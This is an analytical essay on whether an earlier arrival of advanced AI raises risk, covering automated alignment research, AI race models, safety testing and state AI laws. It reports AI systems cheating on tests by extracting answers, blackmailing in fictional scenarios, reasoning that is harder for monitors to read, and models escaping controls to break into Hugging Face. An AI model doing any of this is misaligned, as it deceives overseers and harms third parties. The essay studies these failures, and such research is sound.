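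The quality of the final submissions, relative to the expert's, also improved much more slowly than the efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months without accelerating. The tasks were easy to score, too, unlike much alignment research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell to 49% and 40% of its usual level, although with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Both models usually built their own tests in response, as human researchers have to do.

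Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave whole alignment problems to AI agents, which searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and repeated the process. The ten problems included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. For each problem, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

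The best AI methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas more than 150 times and the researchers couldn't revise theirs. But when Chen and colleagues gave the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point, the results did not improve.

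In a further test, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its normal alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, with its full training, closed 72%. If the time after automation is short, the 1,000 units of labour would have to consist of work like this, in which a weaker model does useful alignment work on a stronger one within days.

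A thousand AI researchers may be worth less than a thousand independent ones. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique. The 30/*n* calculation assumed that each new direction was an independent attempt, but copies of one model that keep proposing the same idea are closer to a single attempt.

### Whether the labour can be trusted

Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they are relatively safe to automate. A benchmark measures whether a fix works, so nobody has to rely on the AI's or a human's opinion. They contrast this with problems such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, where flawed human judgement can let an AI's mistakes through. A longer window would give researchers time to develop reliable tests for some of these problems. At present, even experienced people often disagree about which safety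 research is worth doing. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 comparisons between pairs of research proposals, selecting for cases where people agreed, and still estimates that a human researcher would match the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time.

Even on the measurable problems, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). For example, Claude extracted the answers to a test from a remote service and picked out its most favourable results. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning.

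That safeguard is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The systems that could supply the most labour may therefore produce the work that is hardest to check. Lindsey's team is trying to monitor models' internal activity directly, which would help if it works well enough in time.

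In 2026 Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so we can't infer from the incidents how often ordinary use goes wrong. But motivated reasoning is a particularly bad flaw in a researcher whose job is to find out whether an AI is safe.

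When the milestone is fully automated AI research, relying on the systems that reach it to solve alignment is also circular. If the first such systems are misaligned, nobody can safely trust them to align their successors. Before that milestone, the trustworthy labour has to come from weaker systems. The Sonnet 5 experiment is encouraging on this point, but it involved two models of fairly similar ability and failures that researchers already know how to measure.

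Time is the other constraint on alignment research. AI that is better at running experiments does more of this research per month, but it may also bring superintelligence sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn naively extrapolated their trend in the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. If better experimenters do shorten timelines, the date of arrival matters less than how AI labour is divided between making systems safe and making them more capable.

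### What alignment research has recently achieved

Progress over the last two years gives some idea of how much a given amount of effort achieves. After finding that its models would sometimes blackmail people in fictional tests, Anthropic looked for training that would stop them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts on older Claude models. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar tests reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

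More surprisingly, training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma had the same effect as training on the best of the examples that resembled the tests, where the AI itself faced the dilemma. It also required far less data, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

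This work did not require twenty-five consecutive years. The team tried many variations on capable models and found that some worked unexpectedly well. That favours Carlsmith's view that research improves as the systems it studies improve, and it should raise our probability that a problem needs only a few units of effort.

The same experiments also show how research can make the premise more likely to be true. Training on cases like the tests improved scores on those tests without reducing misalignment in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A developer that relied on such training would get a misaligned system that looked safe, which is what the premise describes. A rushed developer has more reason to stop when the scores look good, so a short window may lead to more of these mistakes as well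 as fewer solutions.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is evidence against assuming that the field has found a general method, though it is consistent with the earlier successes, since training can carry over to some new situations and fail in others. For the milestones that matter, models will have to behave well in untested situations, where they may have more opportunity to do harm. Hubinger takes a similar view. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

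### Soares's 95%

In the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, Soares put 85% on the capability premise, 95% on alignment difficulty (Carlsmith put 35%) and 95% on the final premise, that deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe, for a combined probability of 77%.

Despite the 95%, Soares doesn't think the problem is equally hopeless on every date. He wrote that most of the remaining hope came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect", and his numbers fit this. Of the 23% chance that the three premises are not all true, 15 points come from APS systems not arriving by 2070 and only 8 from things going well after they do. When Carlsmith asked how the estimate would change if advanced AI arrived after 2070, Soares replied that the odds would be much better.

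It is less clear how much his estimate varies *before* 2070. The 95% is an average over all the earlier years, so the estimate can't vary much unless he thinks late arrival is unlikely. If he thought arrival was equally likely in the first and second halves of the period, his estimate for the second half would have to be at least 90%. If he thought early arrival was 90% likely, his estimate for late arrival could be as low as 50%, since 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

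Soares's reasons suggest that how much people understand when automation begins matters more to him than whether the period after that lasts three months or three years. He expects alignment to be too hard to finish between the moment one team has a sufficiently capable system and the moment someone deploys one, though not harder than anything people have ever done. Carlsmith expects this period to be longer and the work in it to be more useful, so AI labour reduces the importance of the date much more on his assumptions than on Soares's.

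Soares's 95% also reflects more than technical difficulty. He expects developers to feel so much pressure that they would use a misaligned system even if it didn't look very good. Anyone who borrows his figure has therefore already included some of the pressure to deploy.

He gave these estimates before AI could do alignment research. The experiments by Kutasov, Chen and their colleagues make 95% look too high for failures we can measure, because AI and human researchers have both reduced those failures considerably in a short time. The experiments are weaker evidence about failures that no benchmark covers, or about systems that can recognise and mislead their testers.

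### Numbers for each window

We can estimate alignment difficulty for each date by combining the model without AI labour and the model with 1,000 units of it, weighted by the probability that that much labour is trustworthy and available in time.

| Chance that the AI labour is usable | 3-year window | 10-year window | 25-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on every date | 86% | 65% | 33% |
| 50% on every date | 55% | 45% | 27% |
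| 30%, then 50%, then 70% | 68% | 45% | 25% |
| 100% on every date | 25% | 25% | 21% |

The row in which the chance rises from 30% to 70% seems the most reasonable. Automated research already works on well-measured problems, so AI labour deserves some weight even in a three-year window. But the hardest problems lack reliable tests, and monitoring is getting more difficult. A longer window gives people more time to develop those tests and improve monitoring, and probably more time to use AI labour once they have it. The weights are a judgement, and someone more impressed by the Sonnet 5 result could reasonably start at 50% instead of 30%.

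These are the chances that alignment research is unfinished when the systems arrive. The alignment-difficulty premise also requires misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy. If we assume for illustration that they would look attractive in 80% of the cases where the research is unfinished, the premise's probabilities are 54%, 36% and 20%. That 80% could also vary with the date, since better tests would lower it and stronger competition could raise it.

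## Estimating the pressure to deploy for each date

Even if a system is very hard to align, people may choose not to use it. Carlsmith points out that if engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, we would expect people to give up flying. Companies also lose money when their products fail. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. To judge the deployment premise for different dates, we need to know why anyone would release a misaligned system, and which of those reasons change with the date.

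### Beliefs, benefits, costs and competition

Developers may release a misaligned system because they believe it is safe. The accuracy of that belief depends on how hard they test, how good their tools are, what they have learned from earlier failures, and whether the system is deceiving them. The date matters a lot because, for a given milestone, the system's ability to deceive is roughly the same in 2030 and 2050, but testers in 2050 have had twenty more years to improve their methods.

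The benefits of deployment depend much less on the date, because most of them are determined by what a system can do, and the milestone already specifies that. Carlsmith's list of benefits includes profit, power, prestige and solving social problems. To illustrate the temptation to deploy, Carlsmith imagines a laboratory of genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic, the laboratory's owner would be under strong pressure to use them, even if they might seize power given the chance.

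Deterrents to deployment include lawsuits, regulation, lost reputation and danger to the developers. That danger is much the same in any year, but laws and liability rules take years to develop, so they may be weaker if the systems arrive early.

Competition can make developers accept risks they would otherwise refuse. A company with a secure lead has time to work on safety. If a rival is close behind, the company may cut that time, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. Much of the harm would fall on other people, as with carbon emissions, and each company may think its own release adds little to the total danger. The strength of this pressure depends on how many rivals there are and how close they are to each other, which can't be inferred from the date alone.

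Competition doesn't always make companies neglect safety. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, yet Carlsmith notes that we don't see a race to the bottom on safety in pharmaceuticals. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised minimum safety standards enough to prevent one. A drug company that skips its trials can't sell the drug, so skipping them doesn't help it compete. This is a good reason not to infer reckless AI deployment from competition alone, and to check whether rules would stop a careless AI developer from profiting by being first.

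### A race with a length

The claim that short timelines increase the pressure to deploy needs a model in which the length of the race can vary. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides one. Two developers work through W rounds to reach a prize B, such as supremacy in some area of AI. In every round they also share a smaller benefit b from the products they sell.

A safe developer pays a cost *c* in each round and completes one step. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and works *s* times as fast, finishing in *W*/*s* rounds instead of *W*. But a developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. Regulators may catch it in any round, and it then loses that round's benefit.

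When B/W is much larger than b, we can ignore everything except the prize. A developer's average payoff per round is then as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | B/2W | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − *p*) × *s*B/W | (1 − *p*) × *s*B/2W |

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish sooner, so they earn more per round if they avoid disaster. Both do better by being safe when B/2W > (1 − *p*) × *s*B/2W, which simplifies to

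*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

We can call this the collective threshold. A different calculation shows which behaviour spreads when developers imitate whoever earns more. Han and colleagues use a standard criterion: safe behaviour wins out if it pays better on average against a population that is half safe and half unsafe. That requires B/2W + 0 > (1 − *p*) × (*s*B/W + *s*B/2W), or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

This is the competitive threshold. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the collective threshold is 0.33 and the competitive threshold is 0.78. For any risk between the two thresholds, all developers race even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful.

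At a 60% risk of disaster, for example, two safe developers earn 0.5 × B/W each. Either can raise its payoff to 0.6 × B/W by becoming unsafe. The other then earns nothing unless it also becomes unsafe, in which case each earns 0.3 × B/W.

In long races, where B/W is much smaller than b, most of a developer's payoff comes from what it earns along the way, and an unsafe developer risks all of it for a prize that adds little. Han and colleagues also include developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, copying comes too late because an unsafe rival's first-round lead is enough to win the whole prize, but in a long race the copier loses only one round's advantage. At a 60% risk, unsafe developers take over in short races, while safe developers and copiers take over in long ones.

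The published payoffs overstate how well copiers do. A copier facing an unsafe rival is unsafe in nearly every round, but the payoff table assigns it no risk of disaster. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of detection, copiers beat unsafe developers in very long races when the risk exceeds 25%. Adding the missing risk raises that threshold to 50%. The main result still holds at a 60% risk, but by a smaller margin.

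### What a shorter race changes

W appears in neither threshold, so once the prize dominates, shortening the race further does not affect which developers prevail. The full payoffs show where the length matters. The table compares developers who are always safe with developers who never are, using the paper's values of B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and *s* = 1.5, with no chance of detection.

| Rounds to the prize | Prize per round | Collective threshold | Competitive threshold |
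|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 33% | 78% |
| 100 | 100 | 34% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 37% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 49% | 64% |

Cutting a race from 100 rounds to 10 barely changes the pressure to deploy. Most of the change comes between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds, as the prize per round falls from well above b to well below it. On this model, an earlier date increases the pressure only if it moves the prize per round from well below b to well above it. Adding a few points of risk for every year the date comes forward would therefore be a mistake.

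The rounds are also steps of development and need not correspond to years. If AI helps researchers complete the same steps in five years instead of twenty-five, W stays the same. Whether a race counts as short depends on the prize. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that some people expect the first country with advanced AI to gain global dominance, and they quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". For a prize like that, B/W could exceed b even in a race that lasts decades. Large revenues from today's products make this less likely, because they raise b.

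Much of the pressure to deploy that people associate with short timelines comes from being close to the milestone, and a later date only postpones that pressure. Developers in 2047 would be as close to a milestone reached in 2050 as developers in 2027 would be to one reached in 2030. Nobody can decide whether to deploy an APS system until it exists, so that decision always comes at the end of the race. For an early date to make deployment more reckless, something else has to differ at that point, such as the quality of the tests, the laws or the number of competitors.

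The model also understates how often racing harms everyone. Below the collective threshold, unsafe development counts as the best outcome for all, because developers reach the prize sooner and the model includes only their earnings. Han and colleagues also let disasters hurt the safe rival, but the short-race thresholds stayed the same, because a safe developer that loses the race has almost nothing left to lose. A catastrophe that disempowers humanity would harm people outside the race far more than it would harm the developers. If we counted those people, the collective threshold would be close to zero, and racing would be against the common interest for nearly any risk up to 78%.

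### More rivals, and more hostile ones

The number of developers has a much larger effect in this model than the length of a race that is already short. With N developers, the collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/*s*, but the competitive threshold becomes

1 − 1/(N × H × *s*), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For *s* = 1.5, this gives 78% for two developers, 88% for three, 94% for five and 98% for ten. With more developers, it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and takes the prize. With only one developer, the formula gives 33%, the same as the collective threshold, so the conflict disappears.

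*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model with no date or race length. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. (This *s* is unrelated to the speed in the other model.) The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams feel some enmity *e* towards each other. At *e* = 0 they don't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

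Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. These effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) whenever µ is less than *en*.

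With µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A higher µ also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety. Changing the date could affect any of these quantities, but we would have to say which one and in which direction.

The race becomes more dangerous if all the teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. That ignorance decreases as the milestone approaches, whichever year it arrives.

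Knowledge of rivals' capabilities has the opposite effect when developers can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while the threshold of safe capability also rises. They can race, keep pace with the threshold, or pause until it catches up. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in this model. This makes sense, since a firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is keeping to the arrangement. Repeated interaction seems closer to the present industry, in which the same companies release models every few months and watch each other's results.

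These models take the pressure to deploy as given and estimate its effect on safety, but pressure also affects the date. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the date as a choice that competing countries make. In its model, the chance of alignment is near zero if a country deploys at once and rises, with diminishing returns, the longer it spends on safety research. Pressure to deploy before a rival therefore brings the date forward and raises the risk.

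An early date can also result from firms having more resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the industry into more firms makes AI arrive sooner and disaster more likely. Giving each firm more resources also makes AI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. Two industries could therefore reach the milestone in the same year with quite different chances of disaster.

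### An experiment on racing

We can test some of these ideas on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 online participants as rival technology companies. Each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units.

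A winner then risked losing everything. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen unsafe development, and proportionally lower for players who had sometimes chosen safe development.

The risk levels make this a fair test of the race model. Unsafe choices don't end the race sooner here, so the thresholds are lower than in the original version. For a nine-round race between players who are always safe and players who never are, the collective threshold is about 13% and the competitive threshold about 66%. We should therefore expect more safe choices at 90% risk, which is above both thresholds, than at 60%, which is between them. Fernández Domingos and Han registered this prediction before running the main comparison, but the two groups chose unsafe development equally often. Their other registered prediction, that people's general attitude to risk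 would affect their choices, also failed.

They then looked for other patterns. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would switch to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. This held whether or not they accounted for the participant's opening move. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just played safe, the one who was ahead tended to choose more safely, but this result was statistically significant (p = 0.048) in only one of the two full analyses. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

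They found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The response to a rival's move is still plausible, and it matches what people do in other repeated games. If it is confirmed, one careless release would spread carelessness more than a general awareness of danger would prevent it.

The experiment doesn't test the claim about timelines, because every group played under the same rule for ending the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the game, kept that rule. Researchers could easily test the claim directly by telling some pairs to expect five rounds and others fifty, keeping the prize the same, and comparing their choices.

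### What developers have done under pressure

The evidence from real companies is messier but more relevant. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), the report relied on eight OpenAI staff or outside testers and attributed the cuts to competition, including from the Chinese company DeepSeek. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for the new models. All three accounts rest on the same report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

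Fifteen months later, some outside testers said they were getting days instead of weeks for testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They also had trouble paying for larger tests, and companies limited how often testers could query the models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed these problems on access being voluntary, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they are testing.

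Tests may have become shorter because competition is wearing down safety, or because companies now release models more often and each release may change less. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning allow the company to improve models without major new training runs, and that it has built automated tests to keep up. One week of testing for an update could involve as much care as six months for a completely new model. We also can't tell from the reports whether companies hurried because they expected the milestone soon or because they had more competitors, since both were true.

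Companies also take their rivals into account in their safety rules. OpenAI's update would allow it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise from the first version. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic mainly justified the change by citing a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all the leading developers do and a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind.

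Anthropic's argument isn't unreasonable. The company warns in its policy that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The change was also less abrupt than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the new version, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

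Both companies are behaving like the copiers in the race model, who are safe as long as their rivals are. That strategy protects safety fairly well in a long race, but in a short one it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. The provisions depend on what rivals do and include no arrival date, so they are good evidence for competitive pressure but only indirect evidence for the claim about timelines. The closest thing to direct evidence is a remark by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who mentioned "the rapid advance of AI" as well as competitors "blazing ahead" when he explained why unilateral commitments no longer made sense.

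Competition hasn't removed all restraint, even among people who expect very short timelines. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after finding failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and monitoring. By September several heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model. However, a company gives up much less by pausing a limited internal trial than by holding back a finished product while a rival sells one.

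Some of the danger doesn't depend on a decision to release a system. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for cases where a system gains real-world influence by escaping its developers' control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. This part of the deployment premise depends on how well companies contain their systems, so competition matters here only to the extent that it makes companies careless about containment.

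### Rules that raise the bottom

AI developers are beginning to face some of the rules that Carlsmith credits in other industries. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

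The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

These rules are evidence against a simple race to the bottom, since governments and companies adopted them while timelines were getting shorter. They have already changed what companies publish. OpenAI, for example, has written a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The approach of powerful AI may have made such rules easier to pass.

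The state laws are still much weaker than drug regulation. They mainly require developers to publish, report and undergo audits, and developers don't need a regulator's permission to release a model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

The race model suggests that this difference matters a great deal, because the chance of detection affects the outcome of long races but disappears from both thresholds in short ones. In a short race, a developer caught cutting corners loses only some of its income along the way and can still win the prize. Han and colleagues found the same when they let the loss continue for several rounds after detection. On this view, reporting rules and small fines would restrain companies competing for ordinary revenue, but would do little to restrain those that believe they are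 close to superintelligence. To restrain those companies, a rule has to be able to take the prize away, for example by preventing a release.

The date clearly affects how much time the laws will have had to work. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, it will happen before Illinois requires its first audit. If it happens in 2036, auditors could have eight years of experience, and legislators will have had time to strengthen the laws. Legislators could also weaken them, but industries that have become safer usually took many years to do so, and a three-year window leaves little time for that.

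### Whether a later date brings more developers

A later date may also make things worse. Carlsmith expects that once somebody can build APS systems, more and more developers will gain the ability unless people act to prevent it. They will differ in how much they care about safety and how confident they are in their own systems, and the most reckless may matter most. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

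The additional developers may also differ from the first ones. Carlsmith points out that developers who spend less on alignment can spend more on capability, so over time the least careful developers may end up with the strongest systems. He also sees a tendency in the other direction, because responsible developers often have more money and talent.

The pressure to deploy depends on how many developers can build such systems before superintelligence arrives or governments gain control of the technology. Later dates should bring more developers, because a later milestone probably gives more companies time to catch up beforehand and may lead to a slower takeoff, which gives them more time afterwards. Relations between countries could also deteriorate in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that an American attempt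 to win could provoke it into doing so. If they are right, an arrival in the near future might involve a less intense international race than one in the 2040s.

But more time could also reduce the number of independent developers. Companies might merge, training costs might drive some out, or governments might agree on limits. Developers also share methods, tests and laws, so their decisions aren't independent. A good alignment technique would make many of them safer at once, which weakens the effect of adding more developers.

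### Numbers for the deployment premise

We can combine the two opposing effects by choosing a number of developers for each window and the chance that each developer deploys a system that does the damage the premise requires. Suppose the three-year window has four developers, each with a 25% chance. The table shows the probability that at least one developer deploys such a system, under different assumptions about later windows.

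| Assumption | 3-year window | 10-year window | 25-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers increase to 6, then 10; chance for each falls to 18%, then 12% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Developers increase to 6, then 10; chance for each falls to 15%, then 8% | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Developers stay at 4; chance for each falls to 15%, then 8% | 68% | 48% | 28% |

In the top row, each developer becomes about twice as careful over the longest window, but the total risk rises slightly because there are more developers. The claim that early arrival makes reckless deployment more likely therefore depends on safety standards improving faster than the number of developers grows.

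Something like the middle row seems most reasonable. Laws and tests are likely to improve with time, and a three-year window leaves out most of that improvement. But nobody has shown that the date itself has a large effect on competitive pressure, and there are good reasons to expect more developers later. The estimates for the deployment premise are rough, so they are rounded to 70% for a three-year window, 65% for ten years (the same as Carlsmith's estimate) and 60% for twenty-five. They do not account for whether an early date leaves less time to respond to warning shots.

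To avoid double counting, cuts in testing time belong under the alignment-difficulty premise, because they affect whether a misaligned system looks attractive to deploy. If rushed testing raised the chance that such a system looks attractive from the 80% assumed earlier to 90% for the three-year window, the alignment-difficulty estimate would rise from 54% to 61%, and the deployment estimate should stay at 70%.

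## What an early date reveals besides lost time

The estimates for alignment difficulty and deployment have mostly depended on what people could do with more time, such as finish research, improve tests and pass laws. But if advanced AI arrives early, we also learn that progress was easier than many experts expected, so it may continue quickly afterwards. Today's companies and governments would also probably be the ones handling the AI, with something like today's methods. Some of these facts would affect the risk even if someone delayed the arrival by ten years.

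### Kokotajlo's sanity check

Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem with Carlsmith in 2021, four years before his group published *AI 2027*. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he argued that Carlsmith's total risk estimate of about 5% was too low to fit any reasonable view of early arrival.

Kokotajlo put the chance that APS systems would exist by 2035 at 60%, thought anything below 30% unreasonable, and expected Carlsmith to accept at least 10%. If the systems did arrive by then, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 50%. Even with a 10% chance of arrival, the risk from systems arriving by 2035 would be 5%, which is Carlsmith's entire estimate. Arrivals between 2035 and 2070 must add something, so the total should be well above 5%.

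The 10% is generous to Carlsmith. Spreading his 65% over the years to 2070 in the two ways described earlier gives a 19% or 26% chance of arrival by the end of 2035. At a risk of 50%, those arrivals alone would add 9 or 13 percentage points to the overall risk. So the argument depends on whether the 50% is right.

Kokotajlo defended it by asking whether Carlsmith's reasons for optimism would still hold in 2035. Carlsmith expected warning shots that would make people wary of deploying systems that might be misaligned. Kokotajlo thought early arrival would mean fewer warning shots, and probably none. He also thought prestigious people would have had less time to start taking the risk seriously, and that institutions would be as incompetent as they had been over COVID.

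He also expected a fast takeoff. If developers could reach dangerous AI soon by scaling up existing methods, they could probably reach much more powerful AI by scaling up a bit more. Overseers would then have little time to study their systems, and policymakers would have little time to react. This affects the disempowerment premise as well as the deployment premise. Carlsmith gave disempowerment only 40% partly because he thought a trillion dollars of damage might not lead to a total loss of control, especially in a slower takeoff.

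Kokotajlo conceded that whether the systems will try to deceive us, and whether they would be willing to disempower humanity, don't depend on the date. He argued that their ability to disempower humanity does, because of takeoff speed. His concession about deception covers only the attempt. Whether the deception succeeds also depends on the testers, who will have had less practice if the systems arrive early.

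He also had a complaint that applies to every date. He said Carlsmith's reasoning was so general that it would put the probability of nuclear war in the past century at about 10%, and the history of close calls suggests that the real risk was higher. Carlsmith replied that his estimate also rested on the possibility that practical alignment isn't very hard, which has no counterpart in the nuclear case, and not mainly on people's general tendency to avoid disaster. But he agreed that, given humanity's record with dangerous technologies, the chance that people ignore clear evidence of risk can't be very low.

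### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agreed that estimating the risk for different dates and takeoff speeds is a helpful consistency check, but he didn't accept that arrival by 2035 implies a risk of at least 50%. Two of his four reasons were that he was less convinced than Kokotajlo that practical alignment would be hard once anyone could build APS systems, and less convinced that misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy, whether because of deception or something else.

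His third reason was that early arrival need not mean a fast takeoff. Existing methods might scale far enough to produce *some* APS systems without quickly reaching strongly superhuman performance at nearly every task, including long tasks and those with little data. Finally, he was more optimistic that people much like those alive today could prevent failures on the scale of total disempowerment. He expected warning shots to help, and guessed that they would come even if APS systems arrived before 2035.

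Only the reasons about takeoff and warning shots have much to do with the date. If alignment is easier than Kokotajlo thinks, the risk is lower in both 2035 and 2060. So the two men could have agreed about how much the date matters and still disagreed about the 50%.

The check does limit how dangerous Carlsmith could consider early arrival. If later arrivals carried no risk, a risk of 28% on one curve or 20% on the other for arrivals by 2035 would account for his whole 5%. If later arrivals carried a risk of 4%, the early figure would have to be about 18% or 14%. He could have thought early arrival several times as dangerous as late arrival, but he could not have accepted Kokotajlo's 50% without raising his total.

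### Warning shots, five years on

Arrival by 2035 now looks likely, so we can begin to check each of their predictions about it. Carlsmith was right about warning shots. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. They were mainly trying to cheat on the tests by finding the answers.

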